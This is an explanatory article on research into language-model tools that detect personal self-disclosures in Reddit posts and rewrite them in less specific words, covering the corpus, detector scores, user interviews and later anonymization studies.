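# Alan Ritter and colleagues on reducing the privacy risks of online self-disclosure with language models

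## Finding personal disclosures in Reddit posts

Self-disclosure means telling other people personal information about oneself. *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (Dou, Krsek and colleagues, 2024) opens with a post on the discussion site Reddit that the researchers describe as hypothetical but representative: "Im 16F I think I want to be a bi M." In a few words, the writer reveals age and gender ("16F", a 16-year-old female) and sexual orientation ("bi M", a bisexual man). The team of seven, which includes the computer scientist Alan Ritter, wanted to help people notice such details before publishing them. They built a detector, a language model that marks the words that reveal something personal, and after interviews with Reddit users they added a model that suggests less specific wording.

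Reddit users write under pseudonyms they choose, and readers don't see their legal names. That makes it easier to ask for support or advice, and to explore parts of one's identity that feel unsafe to explore offline. The personal details in a post usually serve a purpose. In one example from the paper, "I live in the UK and a diagnosis is really expensive", the complaint makes much less sense without the country.

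A pseudonym hides a Reddit user's name, but readers can still use it to connect the user's posts. In *Unpacking the Layers*, Haq, Jangra and colleagues (2025) paraphrase two posts by one user. In the later post, a 20-year-old man with mental health problems says he has a hospital appointment the next day and hasn't told his parents, who are 59 and 60. In the earlier one, he is 19 and writes about a friend who wants to date him. Anyone who reads both learns his age, gender and health problems, as well as details about his parents and friend. Disclosing this much is common. Haq and colleagues ran a classifier over nine months of posts by about 364,000 people who had posted in Reddit's ten largest communities. They estimated that half of these people had disclosed at least five of eleven types of information, though the classifier makes mistakes.

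Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, use the term quasi-identifiers for traits that many people share but whose combination singles someone out. Suppose that in a hypothetical city of a million people, one in a hundred is a nurse and one in a hundred is pregnant. If the two traits were unrelated, about a hundred residents would be pregnant nurses, and one more detail of the same rarity would narrow the group to about one person. Combining such details can therefore reveal who wrote a pseudonymous post, which is called re-identification, even if the post contains no name.

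Privacy software has mostly targeted personally identifiable information (PII), direct identifiers such as full names, phone numbers and email addresses. Microsoft's Presidio, for instance, looks for them with fixed text patterns and a model that recognizes names. Such a tool misses most of what Reddit users reveal. Dou and colleagues credit their project to a 2021 survey in which Pierre Lison and others pointed out that family status or physical appearance can identify a person but is rarely among the categories to detect. PII tools also flag information that isn't a personal disclosure, such as a business's phone number in an advertisement. The usual remedy is to replace the identifier with a mask or a label like "Location", which spoils a message whose writer mentioned the place for a reason.

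Newer PII detectors still miss some personal disclosures. Li and colleagues collected 166 real chatbot queries in which people disclosed something about themselves and ran a current NVIDIA detector on them. Some of the queries contained no PII.

Ritter and Wei Xu are associate professors at Georgia Tech, where Yao Dou was their doctoral student and Tarek Naous also worked on the project. Isadora Krsek, Anubha Kabra and Sauvik Das were at Carnegie Mellon University. Broadly, the Georgia Tech group built the corpus and models, while the interviews ran under Carnegie Mellon's ethics approval. In an August 2024 Georgia Tech article, *New Large-Language Model Can Protect Social Media Users' Privacy*, Ritter called sharing "a personal decision" in which people have to weigh what they gain against the risk. He gave the example of phishing, where an attacker can use personal details to tailor a message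 to the victim. The article attributes the "16F" post to an actual user, but according to the paper, which is the better authority, every example in it is synthetic except for the models' own output.

### The corpus and its 19 categories

To train a detector, the team needed posts with the disclosures already marked by people. They started from a public dump of 35.86 million Reddit posts from December 2022 and removed those flagged as adult content (about 43%), those not in English and those that moderators had taken down, which left 4.01 million. They drew 10,000 of these at random, collected the comments and replies under each, and had two annotators look for personal information. This left 2,415 posts. Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2023), in the first preprint under the same title, specify that they kept a post only if both annotators saw a disclosure in it. The corpus therefore leans toward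 clear cases. It also lacks the adult posts, which probably contain some of the disclosures people would least want traced.

Seven undergraduates, all native English speakers, then highlighted the spans of text that disclosed personal information. Real names and email addresses had already been replaced with synthetic ones. The instructions asked for spans with some context, such as "I live in the US" rather than just "US", because the country name alone doesn't reveal anything about the writer. The students highlighted about 4,800 spans in 19 categories, which the team had refined over three rounds of pilot studies.

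Thirteen of the categories are demographic attributes, which people tend to state briefly: location, age, gender, age/gender (for compact forms such as "20F"), race or nationality, sexual orientation, relationship status, husband or boyfriend, wife or girlfriend, appearance, pets, name, and contact details. The other six are personal experiences: health, mental health, family, occupation, education, and finance. Any detail about a relative goes under family, so a brother's illness is classed as family, not health.

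Two people independently annotated the same text in the last two of ten batches, and the team then resolved the differences. Agreement between the annotators was middling, with an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.88 for age/gender and 0.45 for mental health.

Span length probably explains much of that spread. Age/gender spans average 1.4 words and are hard to get wrong. Mental health spans average 17 words, and the definition includes feelings and states of mind as well as diagnoses. Two careful readers can agree that a writer is disclosing despair but disagree about where the disclosure begins. Of the words that either annotator marked as mental health, both marked only 37%, compared with 82% for age/gender. This disagreement limits how much any detector's score can mean, because the score measures how closely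 the detector matches one settled reading of a post, and some of the "errors" will be readings that another annotator would have defended.

### How the detector works

A separate program first splits each post into sentences. The model then labels each word as the beginning of a disclosure span, inside one, or outside any span. In "I live in the UK and a diagnosis is really expensive", "I" should be labeled as the beginning of a location span, "live in the UK" as inside it, and the remaining words as no disclosure. Together, the labels give the span and its category. A binary version of the detector marks disclosures without categorizing them.

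The team tried two base models, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) and DeBERTaV3-large (435 million). Both are encoders, language models that represent each word in the context of the whole sentence and do not generate text. The team trained them in two stages, first on 4,959 sentences that one person had annotated, then on 802 sentences that two people had annotated and whose disagreements had been resolved, so that the cleaner labels came last. The stages took about 16 and 5 minutes on two graphics processors. The team used another 218 sentences for tuning and 400 for the final test.

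Splitting posts and comments into sentences affected the results more than the choice of model. DeBERTa's main score was 58.99 on whole posts and comments, about 60 on chunks of 64 to 256 words, and 65.71 on single sentences. Most disclosures can evidently be found with little context, though a single sentence can't show who "he" refers to.

Names and contact details are detected differently because the corpus has only 21 spans of names and 14 of contact details, too few to learn from. A classifier first identifies sentences that contain a self-disclosure. An existing name recognizer then searches those sentences for people's names, while Presidio and some added text patterns search them for phone numbers, email addresses and social media handles. Without the classifier, every mention of Taylor Swift would count as a disclosure. The average scores below exclude these two categories.

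### What the scores measure

The main score is partial span F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances two kinds of error, marking spans that are not disclosures and missing spans that are. Dou and colleagues count a partial match as correct if either the predicted or the annotated span contains the other and the overlap is more than half the length of the longer span.

The disclosure "I live in the UK" is a span of five words. If the detector marks "live in the UK", the prediction covers four of the five words and passes. If it marks only "the UK", the prediction covers two and fails, even though a user who saw those words highlighted would understand what they had disclosed. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for PII detectors, instead counts any overlap with a span of the same type as a partial match, so "the UK" would pass there. Partial scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers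 use the same rule.

On the 400 test sentences, DeBERTa scored 65.71 and RoBERTa 64.71. GPT-4 Turbo, which the team prompted with definitions and guidelines but did not train, scored 57.68. These 2024 results are for models that were current then. The table gives each category's partial span F1, size and annotator agreement.

| Category | Spans in corpus | Agreement (alpha) | Test spans | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-4 Turbo |
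|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 783 | 0.53 | 40 | 56.84 | 58.82 | 38.02 |
| Family | 543 | 0.70 | 44 | 58.70 | 49.02 | 58.25 |
| Location | 525 | 0.71 | 41 | 71.26 | 73.33 | 54.35 |
| Occupation | 428 | 0.66 | 44 | 64.44 | 65.22 | 52.75 |
| Age | 308 | 0.80 | 35 | 72.46 | 70.77 | 80.00 |
| Relationship status | 287 | 0.48 | 31 | 41.10 | 43.08 | 42.86 |
| Mental health | 285 | 0.45 | 46 | 64.71 | 63.16 | 52.73 |
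| Age/gender | 248 | 0.88 | 17 | 84.21 | 70.27 | 74.42 |
| Education | 229 | 0.72 | 21 | 68.09 | 69.23 | 51.06 |
| Pet | 192 | 0.48 | 15 | 46.15 | 55.17 | 48.28 |
| Appearance | 173 | 0.68 | 31 | 64.41 | 67.74 | 42.55 |
| Finance | 153 | 0.65 | 33 | 68.66 | 71.43 | 54.55 |
| Husband/boyfriend | 148 | 0.78 | 14 | 75.00 | 70.59 | 68.97 |
| Wife/girlfriend | 144 | 0.70 | 30 | 66.67 | 75.86 | 64.52 |
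| Gender | 110 | 0.79 | 17 | 61.11 | 72.73 | 57.14 |
| Race/nationality | 99 | 0.88 | 8 | 60.00 | 82.35 | 70.59 |
| Sexual orientation | 58 | 0.58 | 12 | 76.19 | 58.33 | 69.57 |

DeBERTa does well on location, finance and partners, and poorly on relationship status and family. Low agreement between annotators partly explains the poor results on relationship status, but not those on family, where the annotators agreed fairly well.

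Many categories have very few test spans. Race/nationality has eight, and DeBERTa's F1 of 82.35 there is possible only if it made nine predictions and got seven right. GPT-4 Turbo's 70.59 means it made nine and got six right, so the gap of almost 12 points is a difference of one span. Because each category counts equally in the average, that span is worth 0.7 points of the overall score, and DeBERTa leads RoBERTa by only one point. All the results come from single training runs. There is no good reason to rank one encoder above the other, and the team used RoBERTa for its interviews.

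The lead over GPT-4 Turbo is more consistent, averaging eight points, with DeBERTa ahead in 13 of the 17 categories. Part of the reason may be that text-generating models, unlike encoders, have no built-in way to refer to a particular stretch of their input. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) make this point in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, and add that researchers therefore resort to improvised prompts, with uneven results. But misplaced boundaries can't fully explain the gap, since it is also eight points on token F1, which scores word by word and is more forgiving about where a span starts and stops. The encoders had also been trained on thousands of examples of what these annotators chose to mark, while GPT-4 Turbo had only a description.

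Where the detector runs matters as well as its accuracy, because a remote server would have to receive the draft that the user is nervous about. Ritter told Georgia Tech that he wanted a path toward "having everything work locally on the user's computer", and an encoder of this size makes that realistic.

Token F1 also explains why the score in the paper's abstract fell from "over 75%" in the first preprint, from November 2023, to "over 65%" in the published version. The first figure is token F1 and the second is partial span F1, so the drop doesn't mean the detector got worse. The preprint's RoBERTa model had a partial span F1 of 62.60. The published DeBERTa model scored 74.17 on token F1, 65.71 on partial span F1 and 48.88 when the boundaries have to match exactly. The team also changed the split between training and test data between versions, so small differences in their scores mean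 little.

These scores don't measure how often the detector raises false alarms on ordinary posts. The test sentences come from posts that annotators selected because they contained disclosures, and 400 sentences contained 479 spans. The corpus excludes three quarters of the original 10,000 posts, and a user who ran the detector on everything would mostly run it on posts like the excluded ones.

### Beyond the Reddit test set

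Dou and colleagues also tested the Reddit-trained DeBERTa on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators found disclosures in 105 of 1,600 sampled human-written turns, and only five categories were common enough to score. The average partial span F1 over those five was 60.64, slightly above the 59.98 average for the same categories on Reddit. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector generalizes.

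The average score overstates how well the detector worked on ShareGPT. Scores fell in four of the five categories, by about 4 points for occupation and nearly 7 for location. The overall figure held up only because the family score, which was based on six spans, rose by almost 18 points. When the categories are weighted by their number of spans in ShareGPT, the average is about 62 there and 66 on Reddit. That is a modest loss for a detector that had not been trained on chatbot conversations. But 106 of the 128 spans were about occupation or location, so the test provides little evidence about other categories. Health and mental health appeared too rarely to test.

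As of December 2026, there appears to be no later published test of the detector and no score for a newer model on the Reddit corpus. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who prompted small GPT models instead of using existing disclosure detectors, including this one, because those were trained on Reddit-style posts. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached an F1 of 70.7 on 50 synthetic texts, or 72.5 with an optimized prompt. Another language model judged which disclosures were correct, without an overlap rule, so these scores can't be compared with DeBERTa's 65.71.

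Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-SD*, sorted answers from 82 interviews about workplace cybersecurity into three categories of their own. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, smaller than the one Dou and colleagues used, scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3B, which runs on a laptop, scored 0.80 with a plain prompt and 0.88 inside a program that selected context for it, split the decision into steps and checked its quotations. The test covered only 12 interviews, and labeling a whole answer is easier than finding the exact words that disclose something. Even so, it would be surprising if fine-tuned encoders still outperformed prompted models on Reddit posts, as they did in 2024, and someone with access to the corpus could easily check.

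The team shares the corpus and models only with researchers who agree to use the corpus for research and not to pass it on, because a tool that helps people find personal details in their own posts could also help a stalker find them. Anyone can see the corpus's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, but to download the files they must give contact information and accept the terms. Such restrictions limit the data open to other researchers, and Jangra, De and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, describe the shortage of openly available labeled data as an obstacle to the whole field. The team also promised that whenever someone requests the data, it will leave out posts that their authors have since deleted. This respects the people who wrote the posts, but two researchers who ask a year apart may not get the same test set.

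## What 21 Reddit users made of the detector

The test scores measure how closely the detector matches its annotators, not whether its highlights are useful to the person who wrote the post. That person knows why each detail is there and who might try to find them. The team asked Reddit users about the detector's usefulness in interviews in the summer of 2023. Dou and colleagues summarize the interviews briefly, and *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) gives the full analysis.

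That paper begins with someone who vents about their in-laws to sympathetic strangers. The benefit is obvious to the writer, but the risk that their partner will recognize them is more abstract. A tool that treated every disclosure as a mistake would be little help, so the researchers wanted one that informs writers and lets them decide what to share. Xu told Georgia Tech that staying off social media would be safest, but she considered that impractical.

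### The interviews

The team recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to be adults in the United States with an active Reddit account and at least three posts. In a first survey, 158 people shared posts of their own that had raised privacy concerns for them. The team kept the people whose posts were mostly text and contained something the model flagged, invited 33 of them and interviewed 21. Of those 21, 12 were women, 16 were under 50, and 15 had at least a bachelor's degree.

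Each participant brought two posts to a video call, one already on Reddit and one written for the study as an example of something they would hesitate to publish. The researchers ran both through the RoBERTa detector and showed participants images of their posts with the detected spans highlighted, first by the binary version and then by the categorical one. Participants said which spans they accepted as risky and which they would change, and rated how helpful each highlight was and how important, sensitive and risky the detail was. Krsek and colleagues report that the interviews lasted 75 minutes on average, while Dou and colleagues report about two hours.

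### The 82% who liked it

According to the abstract of the ACL paper, 82% of participants viewed the model positively. The actual count was 17 of 21, or 81%, and the extra point probably comes from adding rounded figures. Of the participants, 62% (13 people) wanted to use the model on their own posts, 10% (two) saw no need for it themselves but would recommend it to others, and 10% (two) would use it if they disclosed more or if the model improved. Krsek and colleagues also give a total of 17 but divide it into groups of 14 and two, which leaves one person out.

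The "positive" responses covered several attitudes. One participant thought the tool would suit "kids and teens, like people who are new to the Internet", which doesn't mean that participant wanted to use it. Only 13 or 14 people, about two thirds, wanted the existing model for themselves. The sample was also too small to give a precise percentage. Even if the participants had been a random sample of Reddit users, 17 positive responses out of 21 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 60% to 92%. They were also talking to the people who had built the model, which tends to make people more polite.

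Thirteen participants liked that the detector marks particular words, 12 that it made them reflect on what they had written, and 10 that it names the kind of disclosure. One imagined running a draft through it before posting something they were nervous about, to find places where the text could be "less specific to me".

### Accepting a flag and acting on it

The two versions of the detector flagged 851 spans, about 40 per person. (The counts for each version add up to 846, so one of the figures is slightly off.) Participants accepted 58% of the spans (roughly 490) as risky but altered only 15%. Even among the spans they accepted, they altered only 23% (about 115).

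The ratings suggest why people left so much personal information in, which would be a poor result if the detector's purpose were to remove it. Accepted spans that participants altered averaged 3.61 for riskiness and 2.58 for importance. Those they left alone averaged 2.22 for riskiness and 3.74 for importance. Krsek and colleagues conclude that participants were weighing the risk of a detail against what it contributed to the post. For instance, the writer who complained about the price of a diagnosis in the UK might well accept a flag on the country and still keep the country in the post.

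Users rated the spans they left alone as more important and much less risky, which fits that reading, but in many cases they may just have seen little reason to act. With an average riskiness of 2.22, accepting a flag could also be a fairly weak form of agreement. And because each person rated a span and decided what to do with it in the same sitting, some ratings may be justifications of the decision.

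Participants accepted 65% of the categorical detector's spans and 46% of the binary detector's. On the test set, however, the binary DeBERTa did better, with a partial span F1 of 72.29, more than six points above the categorical model's, largely because its task is easier. Participants probably accepted more of the categorical detector's spans because labels such as "health" or "location" gave them some reason for each highlight instead of leaving them to guess. But they altered their text at similar rates with both versions. The labels may have made the highlights seem fair without making people more willing to change what they wrote, and a test of whether such a tool protects its users would have to measure those changes.

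### Why people rejected flags

Participants rejected about two flags in five, usually because they saw no risk in the detail. The team had intended the detector to mark every disclosure and let users judge for themselves. Four of the 21 found it "over-sensitive" and inaccurate as a result, and one of them predicted that people would get "fed up and irritated" and stop using it. Dou and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that the models pose no additional risk when they fail, because the models tend toward overprotection. The complaint is a reason to doubt this, since someone who turns the detector off after too many pointless highlights will also miss the useful ones.

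Other highlights made no sense to the people who had written the words. This is unsurprising, since the detector scores much lower when the boundaries of a span have to match exactly. A span with partly wrong boundaries can earn credit in a benchmark but still make no sense when highlighted.

The detector sometimes flagged disclosures that were normal for the community. In r/Tacoma, Reddit's community for the city in Washington State, highlighting a location doesn't help the writer, since readers assume that most people there live nearby. Five participants wanted the tool to take account of such norms. Dou and colleagues give the example of r/diabetes, where members expect one another to discuss their condition.

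These details may still be worth flagging. Naming the city may be ordinary on r/Tacoma, but anyone who opens the writer's profile can combine it with details from other posts, as a reader could with the two posts that Haq and colleagues paraphrase. A better tool might flag the city only when the writer's other posts make it more revealing. That would require access to the posting history, which the detector doesn't have.

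Participants also rejected flags on hypothetical statements. A writer who asks "what if I lost my job?" hasn't disclosed unemployment, though the wording is similar. The detector processes one sentence at a time, without the name of the community, so it has little context for recognizing a hypothetical that runs over several sentences or a detail that is normal in that community. Splitting posts into sentences raised its test scores but removed some of the context these users wanted it to use.

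Some participants protect themselves by changing details in their posts, such as their age, and didn't need warnings about information they had made up. More context wouldn't help the detector here because only the writer can know that a detail is false, so the tool would have to let people mark it as false. Dou and colleagues suggest that a future version could propose false details that keep the post useful. In some communities this would be a bad idea, because a false age in a medical question could lead to advice that doesn't fit the writer.

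The acceptance rate also doesn't measure what the detector failed to flag. Participants pointed out kinds of disclosure that were missing, and some gaps exist because the 19 categories don't cover religion, political views or hobbies. A person who sees only a few highlights may assume the rest of the post is safe.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

Participants who rejected a flag because they thought the detail wasn't risky may have been mistaken. One of them, P7, had mentioned a 15-year marriage. That doesn't identify anyone by itself, but combined with other quasi-identifiers, such as age and city, it could considerably reduce the number of people who fit the description. The study recorded how risky participants thought such details were, but had no independent measure of the risk.

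People are not especially good at this kind of judgment. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short synthetic comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each. Participants identified the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. In one comment, the model inferred that the writer drove a taxi from the remark that "folks respected me driving them around more". Participants also often thought a model could infer traits that it couldn't. People may be more alert when the comments are their own, or more attached to what they have written. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a user's rejection of a flag as proof that the flag was wrong.

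How risky a detail is also depends on who is reading, and the Reddit users differed in whom and what they feared. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an earlier interview study by Kang and others to help design a later survey about risk estimates. The interview study found that people feared family members, employers and former partners; companies and governments; other members of the same online community; and strangers such as stalkers and hackers. These readers start with different information about the writer. A stranger who learns of P7's 15-year marriage is still far from identifying the writer, but a spouse already knows how long the marriage has lasted and may recognize the writer from a familiar quarrel alone.

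If a detector gives the same highlight in both cases, the writer can't tell from it which reader to worry about. Participants wanted the detector to explain why a span was a problem, and they might have accepted several of the flags they rejected if these had come with a sentence of explanation. Xu told Georgia Tech that future work should give people a better idea of which content is riskier, and compared this to a password strength bar.

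### How far the numbers can be trusted

Everyone in the study lived in the United States, had already worried about a post, and had written posts in which the model detected self-disclosures. They were a sensible group to ask, but the study left out people who worry but whose posts the model doesn't highlight, and people who disclose a great deal without worrying. The second group might benefit most from a warning, or might ignore it.

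The 851 spans make the study look larger than it is. Each participant judged about 40, and a cautious person will tend to accept more of them than a relaxed one, but the statistical tests treated the spans as independent. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of spans per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ were only 0.1, the divisor would be about 5, and the 851 spans would give as much information about the overall acceptance rate as about 170 independent ones. The margin of error around the 58% would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 7. The true correlation could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

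A different weakness of the comparison between the binary and categorical detectors is that everyone saw the binary output first. By the time the labels appeared, participants had already discussed the same post and may have come to agree with some of the highlights, or just become used to the exercise. Showing half of them the categorical version first would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the order. The 19-point gap in acceptance is encouraging for labels but can't be attributed entirely to them.

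Most importantly, participants only said they would make the alterations. One of the two posts was already public, the other existed only for the study, and nobody tracked what participants posted afterward. Their behavior could easily change less than they told the interviewer it would. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings about risky chatbot replies, participants reported that the warnings had changed how they used chatbots. But the logs showed that they challenged or corrected the chatbot after 10.8% of visible warnings, compared with 8.7% of flagged replies whose warning was hidden, and the difference was not statistically significant across participants.

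### The request for different words

Five of the 21 participants (24%) wanted suggestions for rephrasing the spans that the model had marked. One asked, "could you rewrite this for me", in a way that would remove the privacy concern. Without suggestions, they had to either keep a detail or work out for themselves how to disguise it, which is difficult. When Wang and colleagues told their participants which trait a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, only 28% of the rewrites succeeded.

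In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) give experimental evidence that suggestions can change what people submit. They had 188 people talk to a chatbot about using AI in job interviews and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group couldn't edit the transcript before submitting it. Another could edit it freely, and its transcripts contained 2.6% more personally identifiable information after editing than before. The third could also edit freely but saw the identifying details highlighted, each with a suggestion to replace it with a placeholder or vaguer wording. That group removed 41.2% of the identifying information, mostly by using the suggested replacements.

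These were real edits, so they are better evidence of behavior than the interviews, but the 41.2% isn't comparable with the 15% of spans that Reddit users chose to alter. A researcher reading a transcript rarely needs the name of someone's school district, so the participant loses little by using vaguer wording, while a person asking Reddit for advice may need the details to get a useful answer. The experiment also had no group that saw highlights without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggested wording added. It still supports the participants' hunch that a warning works better when it comes with a suggested fix. Dou and colleagues made the request their next task.

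## Rewriting disclosures in less specific words

In response to the interviews, Dou and colleagues defined a task they call self-disclosure abstraction. A model receives a sentence with one disclosure span marked and rewords the span in less specific terms while keeping its point. For example, "I just turned 32 last month" becomes "I recently entered my early 30s". The new words have to fit the sentence, and everything outside the span stays as the author wrote it. The team imagines a tool similar to the writing assistant Grammarly. The detector would highlight disclosures, the user would pick the ones to change, and the rewriting model would offer three alternatives for each.

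### Why the model edits only the span

Paraphrasing also rewords a text but keeps all the information. Abstracting the whole sentence makes the details vaguer, but it can also change words that disclosed nothing. Dou and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "Not 21 so can't even drink really even tho I'm in Korea". They had GPT-4 apply each method to 100 test sentences, and two annotators rated from 0 to 100 how well the results improved privacy and preserved usefulness.

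| Method | What happens to the example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | The order changes, so that "Even though I'm in Korea" comes first and "not 21 yet" comes last | 72.52 |
| Whole-sentence abstraction | It becomes "Not old enough to legally consume alcohol even though I'm abroad." | 80.33 (86.16 if the prompt lists the disclosure spans) |
| Span abstraction | "Not 21" becomes "Not of legal drinking age", "in Korea" becomes "abroad", and the other words stay the same | 85.62 |

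Whole-sentence abstraction scored about half a point higher than span abstraction when GPT-4 was given the spans to abstract. Without the spans, the score for whole-sentence abstraction dropped by almost six points. Identifying the disclosures apparently mattered more than confining the edits to them. Editing only the span has two advantages that the annotators' ratings didn't cover. It keeps the author's other words, so the example still sounds like the person who wrote "even tho", and a user can check a few new words more quickly than a new sentence.

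Even this showcase example loses some of its meaning. South Korea's drinking age is 19, so the writer is probably complaining that an American limit still applies to them there. Replacing "Korea" with "abroad" and "21" with "legal drinking age" hides why being in that country should have helped.

### Training the rewriting model

Dou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the training examples, because people find it hard to come up with several different abstractions of the same phrase. They prompted the model to explain briefly why each span needed abstraction, then to reword the span in three ways. The spans came from 159 posts in the Reddit corpus, and the researchers held back another 50 posts for testing.

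The worked examples in the prompt show that the intended changes were modest. One turns a score of 1470 on the SAT, the American college admission test, into "an SAT score in the upper 1400s", which leaves only a handful of possible scores. Another offers "just started my third decade" for someone who has just turned 32, which is wrong because a person's third decade starts at 20.

The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways. In the sampling method, the model learns to write one abstraction, and running it three times produces three. In end-to-end training, it learns to write all three at once. In iterative generation, it writes them one at a time, with the earlier ones included in its input so that each new one is different. The team tried each method with three formats for the input and output, which made nine models.

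Three annotators rated the output of all nine methods on 60 disclosures. The average scores ranged from 77.17 to 81.53 out of 100, and the annotators agreed only moderately, so the choice of method mattered little. End-to-end training with a plain instruction scored highest. On scales from 1 to 5, its suggestions averaged 3.29 for privacy increase, 4.19 for preserved utility and 4.48 for diversity. The annotators judged that 94.63% of the suggestions fitted the sentence. The second-best method, an iterative model that wrote a rationale before each suggestion, scored slightly higher on privacy (3.41) and lower on everything else. The paper's introduction gives the best model's scores as 3.2, 4 and 4.6, but 4.48 doesn't round to 4.6.

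A privacy score of 3 means the suggestions "moderately obscure sensitive details", and a 5 means they remove nearly all specifics. The annotators judged how vague the new words looked to them. Nobody tried to work out the original details from the rewritten text or identify who wrote it.

In an example on a poster by Dou and colleagues, the model suggests replacing "I live in New Mexico" with "I reside in a state bordering Mexico". Only four states border Mexico, so the new wording is less vague than it sounds. One could measure the gain in privacy more directly by estimating how many people fit the description before and after the change, as Li and colleagues do to score the privacy of chatbot queries.

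### What the suggestions look like

The ACL paper prints the best model's suggestions for eight randomly chosen disclosures, and they vary a lot in quality. One man writes "[22M] [21F] My girlfriend cheated on me with a coworker". The model replaces "My girlfriend" with "My partner", but this hides almost nothing because the tags still give both people's ages and genders. The user could abstract the tags separately, since the detector has a category for them. Another writer asks whether events at work have worsened "my PTSD from the military" or caused a new PTSD. The suggestion "my mental health condition" usefully removes the reference to military service, but the end of the sentence still mentions PTSD.

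Some suggestions barely change the information. "I am an International Student" becomes "I am a student from another country", which is a paraphrase with no privacy increase on the team's own scale. "I am gay" becomes "I identify as LGBTQIA+", which is less specific but would do little to help someone hide their sexuality from a hostile relative.

Other rewrites remove details the reader needs. One replaces a mention of taking 10 mg of amitriptyline, a drug sometimes prescribed for sleep, with "I tried a prescribed medication for a short period of time". If the writer is asking for medical advice, the drug's name may be the most important detail in the post.

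The most worrying example comes from someone who has taken antidepressants for six months and wants to kill themselves every day. The suggestions use the phrases "a profound sense of despair", "intense feelings of hopelessness" and "extreme sadness and discomfort". All three hide the suicidal thoughts. A reader who would have urged the writer to get help at once, or a moderator watching for such posts, might not recognize an emergency. This is another exception to the team's claim that its models add no risk when they fail. A tool like this shouldn't offer to soften such a statement, even though the user can reject the suggestion.

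### Rating which disclosures matter

To help users choose what to abstract, the team trained a second model to rate how much readers need each disclosure. A low rating means the writer can delete the disclosure, a moderate rating means it adds something but can be vaguer, and a high rating means it should stay unchanged. Unlike the detector, this model is given context. It gets the post's title and body and, if the disclosure is in a reply to another comment, that comment too.

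People often disagree about these ratings. In one example, someone asks in a post at what age readers wanted to settle down, and a commenter answers that they married at 23, after finishing a master's degree. Of three annotators, one would keep the degree because it marks a stage of life, one would make it vaguer, and one would delete it because the question was only about age. Across the data, all three annotators agreed on 24% of the disclosures, two agreed on 65%, and all three differed on 11%.

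Because of this disagreement, Dou and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any of the three annotators. By that rule, their best fine-tuned Llama model scored 80.37% and GPT-3.5 scored 80.98%. These scores are consistent with a test set of 163 disclosures, which would mean GPT-3.5 got one more disclosure right.

The rule also makes the task much easier. A random guess among three ratings matches a unanimous verdict one time in three, a two-to-one split two times in three, and a three-way split every time. If the test set has the same mix as the whole, guessing scores 0.24 × 1/3 + 0.65 × 2/3 + 0.11 × 1, or about 62%. Always giving the most common rating would do at least as well. The model's 80% is only about halfway from guessing to a perfect score. The figure also counts all errors equally, although advising someone to delete an essential detail is worse than advising them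 to keep a trivial one.

The interviewees also considered risk, which this model doesn't rate. A detail that is essential to a post can also be the one that identifies the writer.

### Tests against models that guess personal traits

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran the direct test that the ACL paper lacks. They applied the detector from Ritter's team and an abstraction model to comments from 426 real Reddit profiles, automatically replaced every detected span, and asked GPT-4 to guess eight traits, including age, location and occupation. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% correctly from the unedited comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure software had masked the identifiers. The abstracted text was more useful than the masked text but revealed more personal information, so GPT-4 must have guessed more than 66.3% of the traits correctly from it.

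That result is partly by design. Abstraction deliberately keeps some information, such as the writer's gender and rough age in "I'm a teenage girl", and a test of trait guessing counts this as a leak. The loss of precision can still protect the writer. When Staab and colleagues applied a stronger rewriting method of their own, GPT-4 still guessed 46.1% of countries correctly after three rounds, but only 1.3% of cities. Someone who guesses a writer's traits also hasn't yet re-identified the writer.

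A more basic problem is that people reveal things without stating them. One commenter in the study mentions walking past to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The commenter names no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the commenter probably lived there. Staab and colleagues also give the example of a person who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. If a tool makes only the current age vaguer, anyone who knows that the first iPhone came out in 2007 can still calculate it.

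In their own method, one language model acts as the attacker and finds such clues by guessing the traits and explaining its reasoning. Another then rewrites the passages behind the guesses. They repeat this up to a set number of rounds, stopping early if the guesses fail. With GPT-4 in both roles, the attacker's accuracy fell to 41.6% after five rounds. GPT-4 was also the final attacker, however, and a check with other models suggested that this made the last round look about 4 points better than it was. Without the attacker's guesses, the rewriting ended about 10 points worse.

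The extra privacy comes with some loss of meaning. In a study with 50 people, the score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, on a scale from 0 to 1. Azure's masked text scored lower, at 0.47. The rewriting method doesn't guarantee that any particular word will stay unchanged.

It also doesn't require a company's server. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters, about the size of the Georgia Tech team's rewriter, on records of such cycles. On synthetic profiles, these models balanced privacy and usefulness as well as GPT-4 did, and they protected privacy better than GPT-4 after enough rounds of revising their own output. A user could run one on their own computer to revise a draft.

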